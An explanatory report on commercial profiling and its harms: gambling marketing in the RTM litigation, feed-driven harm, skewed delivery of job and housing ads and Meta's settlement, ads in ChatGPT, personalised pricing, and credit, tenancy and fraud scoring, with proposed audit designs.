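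If the general advertisement produced 1.5 buyers per thousand people and the personalised one 10% more, the trial would need about 1.1 million people in each group to detect the difference. Few academics could recruit that many, but it is a small fraction of the users of Facebook or ChatGPT.

To test for manipulation as well as influence, the researchers could tell a random half of the buyers exactly how the system had chosen and worded their advertisement, and offer every buyer a free refund. If many more of the informed buyers returned the product, that would be evidence that the influence had depended on buyers not knowing about it.

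Researchers could take people who were about to see betting advertisements, withhold the advertisements from a random half, and compare how much money each half deposited. They could report the result separately for people who had earlier tried to limit their own gambling. This design would avoid sending extra gambling advertisements to people who may be addicted, which would be unethical.

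## Documented harm to vulnerable people

The evidence that profiling harms vulnerable people comes mainly from court cases, a leaked document and interviews. The harm can start in different ways. An advertiser may target vulnerable people on purpose. For example, a fake clinic could buy a list of people in recovery from addiction. The ad delivery system may also find vulnerable people, such as someone with a gambling problem, without the advertiser asking it to. Or a feed may keep showing someone a painful subject because they once lingered over it, even if nobody is selling anything.

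### A gambler and his bookmaker

The fullest record concerns a British man anonymised in court as RTM, who had overcome a gambling problem by early 2019. He sued the online bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data in the two years before that. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that he lost more than £45,000 over ten years, a much longer period than his claim covers.

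RTM used his legal right to a copy of his data to find out how the bookmaker had profiled him, and he learned far more during the lawsuit. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the company held about 500 behavioural data points on each customer at any one time and kept updating them. Some were inferences, such as a customer's favourite time of day for gambling or whether the customer was "high value". The marketing team used models to predict what customers might do next. One estimated how likely customers who bet outside matches were to also bet during them. Another estimated which bingo players would try side games, and a third flagged customers who were abnormally active in a particular game, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

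The models marked RTM as a high-value customer. He alleged that he then received an average of about two marketing emails a day (UK Human Rights Blog, *Gambling with Consent*, 2025). The emails offered bonuses and new products and showed how much he could have won. The company used customers' responses to its campaigns to refine later ones.

A separate system, meant to stop marketing to customers at high risk of harm, never flagged him. Its financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of the customers its marketing team valued most might also be the ones most at risk.

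The bookmaker used models to find people who gambled a lot, a group that includes people who cannot stop. No court has found that it set out to target addicts. The case resembles those in which an ad delivery system finds vulnerable people even when the advertiser has not sought them, except that this bookmaker had built the system itself. The incentive to target heavy gamblers is common in the industry. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of gamblers who had a problem or were at risk of one.

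### What the courts decided

The lawsuit depended on whether RTM had agreed to any of this. Data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. He received no marketing emails until late July, two days after the bookmaker recorded a change in his preferences that he could not remember making. The company's records showed that in April 2018, when it rewrote its terms to meet new privacy rules, he ticked every box and chose to continue with his current preferences. He said that if he had done so, it was to make the material go away.

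In January 2025 the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled that he had not validly consented. She accepted that he had clicked without thinking about what he was agreeing to, and that his gambling problem had impaired his decisions about gambling throughout the period. In her view, consent bound up with a craving to gamble was not free enough to justify using his data to sell him more gambling. She thought the 2018 process gave the bookmaker good grounds to assume that customers in general had made a real choice, but did not prove that this customer had. She also accepted that he had been astounded to learn of an operation "to play his own behaviour back to him as targeted marketing". Headlines repeated her description of the profiling as "parasitic", by which she meant that it had no purpose apart from the marketing, and so had no separate legal basis if the marketing was unlawful.

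The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision on April 21, 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*. It held that the test of consent is objective: a company has to show that the customer signalled agreement, for example by ticking a box, that the request was clear and that the choice was real. The company does not have to show what was in the customer's mind, and his addiction is irrelevant to whether he consented. Lord Justice Warby reasoned that a company can design a process that gives people in general a genuine choice, but that under the High Court's test even the best process would leave it exposed to claims. The court also found that the bookmaker had not had a fair chance to answer the judge's theory, which RTM had never put forward.

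The bookmaker and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had proposed a middle course, in which consent might be invalid if the company knew or ought to have known about the addiction. The judges rejected that too, so under the current law of consent, a bookmaker can hold valid consent from someone whose addiction its emails make worse. Warby suggested that marketing to someone whom a company knows, or should know, to be unable to choose freely might still breach its separate duty to use personal data fairly.

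RTM's claims that the bookmaker used his data unfairly remain undecided. He also argues that the data revealed a gambling addiction and so counted as special-category data, which covers health and similar matters and has stricter legal protection. The bookmaker had conceded that it could not rely on its own commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler, but the High Court made no finding that it had such grounds. The case is due to return to that court. Meanwhile, on September 28, 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal. According to its case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, the main issue he raised is whether the test for consent is purely objective.

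No court has yet decided whether the marketing made RTM gamble more. The High Court left compensation for a later hearing, so the extra losses and distress he attributes to the emails remain allegations. After the 2025 judgment, the bookmaker said it had made "significant changes" to its controls over the previous six years. Its parent company, Flutter, told SBC News that it was "absolutely committed to player protection" (*Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court*, 2026).

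### Facebook and teenagers' moods

The Facebook document on teenagers' moods that leaked in 2017 reportedly covered moments when they needed a "confidence boost", which raises the possibility that an advertiser might deliberately choose vulnerable people. Facebook acknowledged that one of its researchers had done the analysis and that the company had shared it with an advertiser, but denied that it was meant for targeting. It said the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

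Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on Facebook's global public policy until 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling worthless or helpless, and that it shared this information with advertisers. In her example, a girl who deleted a selfie might be a good prospect for a beauty product at that moment. Meta described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

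The two accounts conflict on whether advertisers could reach individual teenagers at a low moment. Even the version Facebook admits to could be useful to an advertiser. If a report showed that teenagers' confidence tends to sink on certain evenings, a cosmetics firm could advertise to all teenagers on those evenings without knowing how any one of them felt. Campaign records and internal messages from the period would show whether anyone did this or what Wynn-Williams described. Neither the document nor the testimony identifies a teenager who received such an advertisement, so they are evidence of a capability and perhaps a sales pitch, but the harm is still an allegation.

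### Weight-loss advertisements

Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed people with histories of dieting, body stigma and disordered eating about the weight-loss advertisements they saw online. Interviewees said the advertisements lowered their self-esteem and worsened existing anxieties about food and exercise. Some had found ways to resist the advertisements.

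The researchers blame three features of targeted advertising. Personal data persist, so an old interest in dieting can keep attracting advertisements after someone has begun to recover. Crude models of relevance may treat anyone who reads about food or exercise as a customer for diet products. Designs that encourage people to engage with advertisements can also encourage unhealthy behaviour. They borrow the term "slow violence" for this harm, which builds up gradually and is hard to trace to any one advertisement.

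The interviews are good evidence of how the advertisements felt to people who found them distressing. They cannot show how many others with similar histories were unaffected, or how the interviewees would have fared without the advertisements. The interviewees also could not tell whether an advertiser had targeted people like them or the delivery system had selected them.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) could partly separate those two explanations. The researchers followed 132 Facebook users for three months and classified more than 32,000 of the advertisements they saw. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see advertisements of the kinds that participants considered problematic, such as scams and clickbait. For 22% of the problematic advertisements, the advertiser had set no specific targeting,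 and the researchers inferred that Facebook's delivery system played a significant part in the uneven distribution. They measured who saw the advertisements but did not follow up what happened to those people afterwards.

### A feed that keeps returning

The clearest case in which a court linked harm to a social media feed is that of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from London who died in 2017 after a period of depression. The inquest in 2022 heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had also sent her emails recommending posts about depression, and one of its executives apologised at the inquest.

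The coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that the platforms' algorithms had supplied some of the material without her asking for it, and that it had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. This finding about the harm itself goes further than the courts have gone in RTM's case. It rests on a close examination of one person's life, and the coroner could not observe what would have happened with a different feed.

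The material came from ordinary users rather than advertisers. An interest model can have this effect on someone in distress through the same feedback that could bring Dana more betting advertisements.

### Confiding in a chatbot that sells advertising

People may tell a chatbot about problems that a feed would have to infer. *Queering the Audits* reports a workshop in which Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked 16 queer people with backgrounds in AI to look for harms in four types of system. Four participants spent half an hour on a free chatbot that chooses advertisements using what people disclose about their identity, relationships, mental health and money.

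The auditors expected that a user who mentioned a gambling problem might get casino promotions, and that one who discussed debt might be steered towards predatory loans. Queer users might see advertisements for conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The auditors also saw a conflict of interest, because users could not tell whether a recommendation was meant to help them or to earn money. Users who opted out might lose features they relied on.

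The auditors worked from a written description of such a chatbot and did not test a product, so their list shows harms a well-informed group would worry about, none of which the study observed in users. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive conversations in ChatGPT. Testers could check part of that claim by disclosing a gambling problem from one set of accounts and a love of gardening from another, asking the same harmless questions about weekend plans from both, and counting the betting advertisements each set received.

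For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Many had disclosed sensitive details, and the risks that worried them included profiling and advertising. Most accepted those risks because the answers were useful, but they were much more guarded about abortion because they feared prosecution or harassment.

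### What would have happened anyway

People with a gambling problem look for places to bet, and people with an eating disorder may search for diets. If they see a lot of gambling or diet content, that does not show that a platform led them to it or that the content made them worse.

RTM's own history illustrates the difficulty. He received no marketing emails for about three months after activating his account. The emails probably began because he had changed his settings, and he may have done that because his gambling was already getting worse. If his losses rose after the emails began, either the emails or the worsening problem could explain the increase.

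A trial that withheld betting advertisements from a random half of people would avoid this problem, and a bookmaker could run a version with emails. Among customers who sign up for emails on the same day, it could start emailing a random half immediately and the rest three months later, then compare the two groups' deposits over those three months.

For feeds, researchers would need to separate what people seek out from what the platform adds. Suppose a platform recruited volunteers with a history of gambling problems and randomly assigned half of them to a modified version of the app. In that version, the interest model would ignore everything they had done that related to gambling, but search and the accounts they followed would work as before. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

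| Per person per week | Ordinary app | Modified app |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling items the person searched for or followed | 12 | 12 |
| Gambling items the platform chose | 28 | 5 |
| Money deposited with bookmakers | £50 | £44 |

Here the platform's use of gambling behaviour would account for 23 extra items and £6 of the £50. The other £44 would reflect the person's own habits and everything else the trial did not change. If people on the modified app searched for more gambling content than people on the unmodified app, that would suggest they were replacing what the feed no longer showed them.

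Automated accounts can measure the platform's role without exposing anyone to harm. For *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 56 of them on TikTok. In one of their two studies, some accounts only scrolled, while others also liked, commented on or shared about one video in ten. The researchers ran two copies of each account, and many accounts at the same time, to reduce the influence of chance and changing advertising campaigns. Advertisements made up 29.4% of the videos overall in that study, but liking and sharing raised the proportion to as much as 37.6%. Because the accounts followed a script, the researchers could tell which actions had prompted TikTok to show more advertisements.

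None of those accounts imitated a vulnerable person, but the method could easily be extended to do so. One set of accounts could like twenty dieting videos on the first day while another liked twenty gardening videos, and then both could scroll without reacting to anything. The number of days before the dieting accounts stopped receiving extra weight-loss material would show how long the initial likes influenced the feed. This test would measure only exposure, and measuring its effects on people would still require a trial with volunteers.

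### How common the harm is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many vulnerable people commercial profiling has harmed. Interviews and court cases can document harm to particular people, but they can't show how common it is. RTM's lawyers suggested that gambling companies may have illegally profiled thousands or tens of thousands of vulnerable customers, but this estimate came from one side of a lawsuit, before the appeal, and counts people profiled rather than people harmed. The High Court judge wrote that direct marketing could fairly be called dangerous for a small minority of online gamblers. In a separate case in 2024, the Information Commissioner reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for sharing customers' data with advertising companies without valid consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

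Averages across all customers could easily hide the harm. Suppose a bookmaker has a million customers, 10,000 of whom have a gambling problem, and its emails cause one in ten of those people to lose an extra £2,000 a year. Those thousand people would lose £2 million in total, which could mean missed rent or unmanageable debt for many of them. The average loss across all customers would be £2.

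## Unequal offers: jobs, housing and prices

RTM could see the emails that the bookmaker sent him, but a woman who is never shown a job advertisement can't complain about it, because she doesn't know that the job was open. American law forbids discrimination by sex or race in employment, housing and credit, and the big platforms no longer let advertisers in the United States choose an audience by sex or race for such offers. Even when an advertiser targets everyone, the people who see the advertisement can still be mostly of one sex or race.

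### How an open invitation reaches mostly men

Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic, lets every adult in town see the advertisement and bids $1 per click. The platform predicts that 1% of men and 0.8% of women will click, so showing the advertisement to a man is worth $0.010 and showing it to a woman is worth $0.008. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.009 for everybody, the garage wins only the auctions for men, and no women see its advertisement. In practice, rivals' bids vary from moment to moment, so women usually see it less often than men rather than never.

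A skew can also arise when men and women are equally likely to click. If cosmetics firms bid heavily for women, the garage will reach fewer of them with its $0.010. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement about careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both sexes. It reached over 20% more men than women because women were more expensive to reach, although women who saw it were at least as likely to click. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list this competition as one of three main causes of skew, along with the platform's predictions of relevance, which may rest on stereotypes, and real differences in how often groups respond.

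The best-known measurements come from Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They bought Facebook advertisements with the same targeting and compared who saw them. Facebook showed bodybuilding advertisements to an audience that was over 80% men, and cosmetics advertisements to one that was over 90% women. For job advertisements, the team estimated these audiences:

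| Job advertised | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

The researchers also found racial skew in who saw housing advertisements. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so they uploaded lists of voters from North Carolina, whose public voter records include it. Each list combined Black voters from some regions with white voters from others, so the researchers could work out the racial mix of viewers from Facebook's report of where people had seen the advertisement.

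In another test, the team made the images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the picture. The delivery stayed skewed. Viewers could not have been reacting to the picture, so the platform must have begun sorting by what its software recognised in it.

### Separating skew from qualifications

One possible defence of the lumber result is that more men than women have worked in the industry. The skew might be lawful if the platform showed the advertisement mostly to people qualified for the job, and a count of viewers alone cannot rule that out.

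Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, avoided the problem by advertising jobs in pairs. The two jobs required the same qualifications, but one employer's existing staff included many more women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers were overwhelmingly men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers ran both advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Factors that affect delivery drivers in general, such as who holds a driving licence, who is online or how much rivals are bidding, apply equally to both advertisements, so they can't explain a difference between the audiences the two advertisements reached.

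Suppose two employers' advertisements each reach 5,000 people, and women make up 45% of one audience and 40% of the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million trials. The test measures only the difference between the two percentages, so neither needs to be 50%.

The team ran three pairs, which also covered software engineers and sales staff, on both Facebook and LinkedIn. Facebook's delivery was skewed by sex in line with each employer's existing workforce, and qualifications could not explain the skew. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large advertising business can operate without it, though three pairs are too few to rule out skew in other jobs. Corpus and Koenecke cite a later audit in which the same researchers applied the method outside employment and found that advertisements for predatory colleges were more likely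 to reach Black users than white ones.

A platform can still object that forcing equal delivery wastes advertisers' money when groups respond at different rates. Corpus and Koenecke accept that this is true even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. If women click less often on an advertisement for mechanics, a garage that pays for an even split will get fewer applicants. But leaving the skew alone harms the women who would have applied, especially those who are already mechanics.

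### The settlement with Meta

In 2019 the US housing department accused Facebook of discriminatory housing advertising. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled with Meta on the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and gave up a version of its lookalike tool it had offered to housing advertisers. It also agreed to change how it delivers ads, under the supervision of a court and an outside reviewer.

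Meta launched the resulting variance reduction system for American housing advertisements in January 2023 and planned to extend it to jobs and credit. Advertisers must declare that a campaign belongs to one of these categories. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, the system compares the mix of people who saw it with the mix of people eligible to see it. A controller then adjusts its bids in later auctions to bring the two closer together. For example, if half of the eligible people are women but only 42% of the views have gone to women, the controller adjusts bids to reduce the eight-point gap.

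The system needs each viewer's sex and race to do this. Meta uses the sex that people gave in their profiles. For race, it combines a person's surname and neighbourhood with census figures to estimate a probability. It then adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal little about any individual.

The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the end of 2023. The gap between the eligible audience and the people who saw an advertisement had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and no more than 10% for estimated race or ethnicity in 81%. These targets still allow considerable skew. If half the eligible audience were women, a campaign could send 60% of its views to men and meet the 10% limit.

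Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real advertisements in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget bought less exposure for everyone. They also criticised the settlement for counting views rather than people. If a platform showed an advertisement for a flat to 1,000 men once each and to 100 women ten times each, the views would be balanced even though ten times as many men had seen it.

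The agreement's end date was June 27, 2026, after which it no longer obliges Meta to run the system. Corpus and Koenecke, who presented their paper that week, described the system as still in operation. Outsiders can check whether it still works because Meta also lets advertisers opt in. They could run an ordinary advertisement twice at the same time, once with the special label and once without, and see whether the labelled one reaches a more balanced audience.

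### Findings in the Netherlands and France

Meta built the system for American advertisements. In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness had bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting them by sex, and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and jobs such as receptionist or nursery teacher mostly to women. Global Witness and local women's organisations took the results to equality bodies.

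In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users, and that it should have monitored and corrected its algorithm. The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It found indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule or system puts one sex at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Meta disagreed with the French decision.

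Neither body can force Meta to change its system, although a court may give weight to their reasoning. Their decisions still address whether Meta's delivery broke the law, a question on which the American settlement produced no ruling. Global Witness's evidence was simpler than the paired tests because it did not control for qualifications. Under European equality law, that gap hurts the company more than the complainant, because once the figures suggest discrimination, the company has to justify them, and it holds the data that could do so.

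### Correcting a skew when some people have no label

Advertisers can also try to correct the skew themselves by running separate campaigns for men and women and setting the budget for each. Imana, Shen and colleagues found that this method reached more people than Meta's system at a lower cost.

Corpus and Koenecke tried it in a real Google Search campaign with a US state agency. The agency was advertising a website with grants and advice for people starting a business, and wanted men and women to see the ads equally often because women owned fewer of the state's businesses. Google labels searchers as male, female or unknown based on their settings and browsing. People labelled unknown tend to leave fewer traces online, which is more common among poorer people, and some are non-binary. Showing the ads only to searchers labelled male or female would therefore exclude some of the people the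 agency most wanted to reach.

Google does not let advertisers target people of unknown sex separately, but it lets them combine this group with either men or women. The researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns so that the agency would not bid against itself. One pair had a campaign for women and another for men plus people of unknown sex. The other pair had a campaign for men and another for women plus people of unknown sex.

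They compared six weeks of this with 31 earlier weeks in which the agency had targeted everyone. The agency ran one campaign that told Google to get as many clicks as possible and another that aimed for conversions, meaning a further click on the website. The figures are men's share among people whom Google had labelled as male or female:

| Targeting | Views, clicks campaign | Spending, clicks campaign | Views, conversions campaign |
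|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55.0% | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| One sex plus unknown | 54.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% |
| One sex only | 52.2% | 49.9% | 52.6% |

Including people whose sex was unknown worked less well than the paper's summary suggests. In the clicks campaign it changed men's share of views by only 0.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 400 more women at the original campaign's scale, and the uncertainty range for the new share includes the old one. Targeting one sex at a time would have reached over 4,000 more women, but it cost more per view. In the conversions campaign it also overcorrected, creating a skew towards men where there had been almost no skew.

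The single-sex figures also show that a view by a woman cost about 10% more than a view by a man, so men received 52.2% of the views even though spending was almost exactly equal. At those prices, the agency would have had to spend a little over 52 cents of every dollar on women to reach both sexes equally. Competition changes the price from week to week, so the advertiser would need to keep adjusting the split.

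All of this depends on the inferred gender labels being right. Suppose Google mislabels one in five men as women and one in five women as men, and 60% of the people who see an advertisement are really men. Google's report would show 56% men (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40), so an advertiser who trusted it would underestimate the skew and undercorrect.

The remedy therefore requires inferring traits that critics of profiling would rather nobody inferred, such as race, to check whether an advert for a flat reaches Black and white users equally. Corpus and Koenecke suggest that platforms show people these labels and let them make corrections, as Google already does, but they admit that this would not give people real control. The remedy also faces a legal problem, because platforms bar American advertisers from targeting by sex in housing, employment and credit. An employer who wants to pay extra to reach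 women therefore cannot split the budget by sex, and only the platform can correct the skew in those areas. The agency could use the method because advice for small businesses falls outside the ban.

### Who sees advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has begun showing advertisements, and they reach people unequally. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an August 2026 study by Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts sent 335 prompts over more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, about one for every 35 conversations.

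Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. This effect compounds, so the odds fall by about 64% over a difference of $50,000 (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). If an account in the poorer neighbourhood had a 4% chance of seeing an advertisement in a conversation, one in the richer neighbourhood would have about a 1.5% chance. Because the 2% figure is rounded, the true fall over $50,000 could be anywhere from 53% to 72%, before allowing for random variation.

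The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They also could not explain the link with income. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted different advertisers. In October, three of the four researchers brought the question of who sees these advertisements to a policy audience at the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

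Income also affects who sees advertisements before any auction takes place, because people who pay for Plus see none. Seeing more advertisements is not obviously harmful, and retail and information companies placed about 57% of those in the study. It would matter more if poorer people were also getting different offers, such as expensive loans, but the study's main result concerns how many advertisements people saw.

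ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to pick candidate advertisements, which could add a new source of skew by race or sex. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-4o changed its judgement of whether a job, housing or loan advertisement was relevant when the search query named a sex or race. The researchers chose cases with large differences, so these don't show how common the problem is. They also tested the effect of the advertiser's name using 878 matched pairs of queries and job advertisements, and a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen-7B scored one job platform 2.7 points higher than another. A small employer could lose auctions to a famous one for a reason unrelated to the job.

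### Three ways to charge people different prices

Two shoppers may see different prices for the same thing because of a random price test, a group discount or personalised pricing. In a random test, a shop shows different prices to people chosen by chance to learn how many will buy at each price. A group discount, such as a student fare or a lower price in one town, applies to everyone who meets an announced or at least simple condition. In personalised pricing, the seller uses data about a particular person to estimate what that person will pay. In public debate, people often treat evidence of random tests or group discounts as proof of personalised pricing.

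The US Federal Trade Commission has investigated the use of personal data to set prices, which it calls surveillance pricing. In 2024 it ordered eight companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, to explain the pricing services they sell. Its staff reported initial findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of them. The tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket. The companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops.

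The staff illustrated these practices with invented examples, partly to protect companies' confidential information. In one, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. Each thermometer costs the same for everybody, so this is steering rather than personal pricing, although she may still pay more as a result. The findings are good evidence that sellers can buy such tools, but not of how often shops have charged a customer more because of her profile.

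For *Same Cart, Different Price* (December 2025), Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, tested prices on Instacart, the American grocery delivery company. They asked 437 volunteers in four cities to put the same goods from the same shops into their baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price. The highest price was on average 13% above the lowest and at most 23% above it, and the totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. The investigators estimated that this could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, but that figure assumes the family gets the higher prices all year. If chance decides the prices, most families would sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

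Instacart said that its tests were random and used no personal data. The investigators found no evidence to the contrary, and the company ended the tests within two weeks of the report. The result is therefore an example of random testing. However, the shop's software could already show neighbours different prices for the same eggs, so those prices could easily be based on profiles instead of chance.

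Evidence of prices set from a profile is much thinner. A 2018 European Commission study tested 160 shopping websites in eight countries by simulating shoppers with different browsing histories and devices. It found price differences in only 6% of its comparisons, and the median difference was less than 1.6%, but 61% of the sites ranked offers differently for different visitors. The dating app Tinder is a clearer case. In 2024 the Commission and national consumer authorities announced that it had been using automated methods to identify people unlikely to buy its premium plans at the standard price, and offering them discounts without explaining why.

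Confirmed cases of profile-based pricing may be rare because the practice is rare or because it is easy to miss. A shop can show everyone a price of $50 and email a $10 voucher only to people its software predicts will hesitate. An audit comparing web pages would find no difference. A better test would use pairs of identical accounts, some pairs with the browsing history of a new parent and others with that of a bargain hunter, and record over several weeks the price of the same goods after vouchers. Differences within a pair would measure the shop's random price testing, and any further difference between the two profiles would measure the effect of profiling.

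### Could personal prices help poorer buyers?

Economists point out that charging everyone the same price can exclude some buyers. Suppose headphones cost $4 to make, and one buyer would pay up to $10 while another, who has less money, would pay up to $6. The shop makes a $6 profit if it sells one pair at $10 and a $4 profit if it sells two at $6, so it charges $10 and the poorer buyer goes without. If the shop can charge them different prices, it can offer her a pair for $5.50. She and the shop both gain, and the richer buyer still pays $10.

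The result changes if there are three poorer buyers for each richer one. The shop then earns $8 by charging everybody $6 and only $6 by charging $10, so it would choose the lower price, which all the buyers will pay. Personal pricing would only raise what the richer buyer pays. Whether personal pricing helps therefore depends on what the shop would otherwise have charged.

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalised pricing with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website. They randomly varied the price businesses paid, trained a model to predict each customer's response, and then tested the resulting personal prices on new customers. Personal prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers paid less than they would have at that single price, but customers as a whole were worse off, because those who paid more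 lost more than the others gained. The customers were businesses, so the experiment does not show whether people on low incomes would pay less.

Whether personalised pricing favours poorer people depends on what the model picks up. A seller wants to know how readily someone will walk away, which depends only partly on income. A poor person who has no car and one shop nearby may accept a high price. In 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office-supplies chain, charged less to people it located near a rival's shop. The areas with lower prices tended to have higher incomes. Staples set these prices by location, but a profile that captured how few alternatives a person had could lead a seller to charge her more individually.

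## When a profile becomes a score

A shop that sets a personal price estimates how one customer will respond to one offer. A score estimates something more general, such as whether a person will repay a loan, look after a flat or commit fraud, and a company can sell it to others that have never dealt with that person. The calculation is much the same. The kind of model that estimated a 2% chance that Dana would click on a betting advertisement could also estimate a 2% chance that she would miss a payment, and a lender that refuses everyone above 1.5% would then turn her down.

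### Loans, homes and insurance

Credit scores are the oldest and most familiar type. A credit bureau collects records of debts and missed payments from lenders and gives each person a number based on how others with similar records behaved. Traditional scores use financial behaviour, but online behaviour also predicts repayment. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Berg, Burg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. They used ten simple details, including the customer's device type, email provider and time of purchase, and whether the customer typed their name in lower case. These details distinguished people who paid from people who didn't slightly better than a credit bureau's score did, with an AUC of 69.6% against 68.3%. Combining the two raised the AUC to 73.6%.

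American landlords buy similar scores. In 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had a good reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher that guaranteed part of the rent. *The Guardian* reported that SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324. The building's minimum score was 443, so its managers turned her down and offered no appeal. She and other applicants sued, arguing that SafeRent counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. In 2024 it settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to limit its use of scores for applicants with vouchers.

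Many American car insurers use credit records to set premiums, so a driver with a clean licence can pay more because of an old credit card debt. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that scores based on these records predict claims, and that Black and Hispanic drivers were more likely to have low scores.

In 2016 Admiral, a British insurer, planned to offer first-time drivers a discount if they let it analyse their Facebook posts for signs of personality. Short sentences, lists and precise arrangements to meet friends would suggest a careful driver, while too many exclamation marks would suggest overconfidence. Facebook blocked the plan just before launch because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide who was eligible for a product. The tests of language models showed that personality guesses from posts are weak, so many careful drivers would have missed the discount.

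### Inside a fraud score

Online shops buy scores to detect stolen cards and fake accounts. One of the best-documented comes from Sift, a San Francisco company. The journalist Kashmir Hill obtained her Sift file and described it in *The New York Times* in 2019. It ran to more than 400 pages and included her messages to Airbnb hosts, years of food orders made through Yelp, and a record of each time she had opened the app of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Many entries also gave her device and internet address. Sift had these records because all three companies were its clients. It has said its system uses more than 16,000 signals.

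Sift uses such records to calculate a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the risk of fraud. It scores different kinds of abuse separately, such as paying with a stolen card or taking over someone's account. Its models learn partly from each client's own records and partly from those of all its clients, so using a phone for fraud at one shop can raise the score of an order from that phone at another.

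The score goes to the client, which decides what to do with it. Suppose one shop accepts orders that score below 60, has an employee check those from 60 to 85, and rejects anything higher. Another shop rejects everything above 70. A customer whose order scores 75 might get it from the first shop after a short delay, but the second would reject it. She would see only a declined payment or a locked account.

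Fraud-detection companies have a good reason to keep their methods secret, because a thief who knew which signals mattered could avoid them. Honest customers also benefit when shops lose less money to fraud. But secrecy also keeps a wrongly blocked customer from finding the mistake. Even a file like Hill's does not show which of its hundreds of entries raised her score.

### When a score counts as a decision

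European law gives people more rights over a decision a computer makes about them than over a profile. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may not subject someone to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

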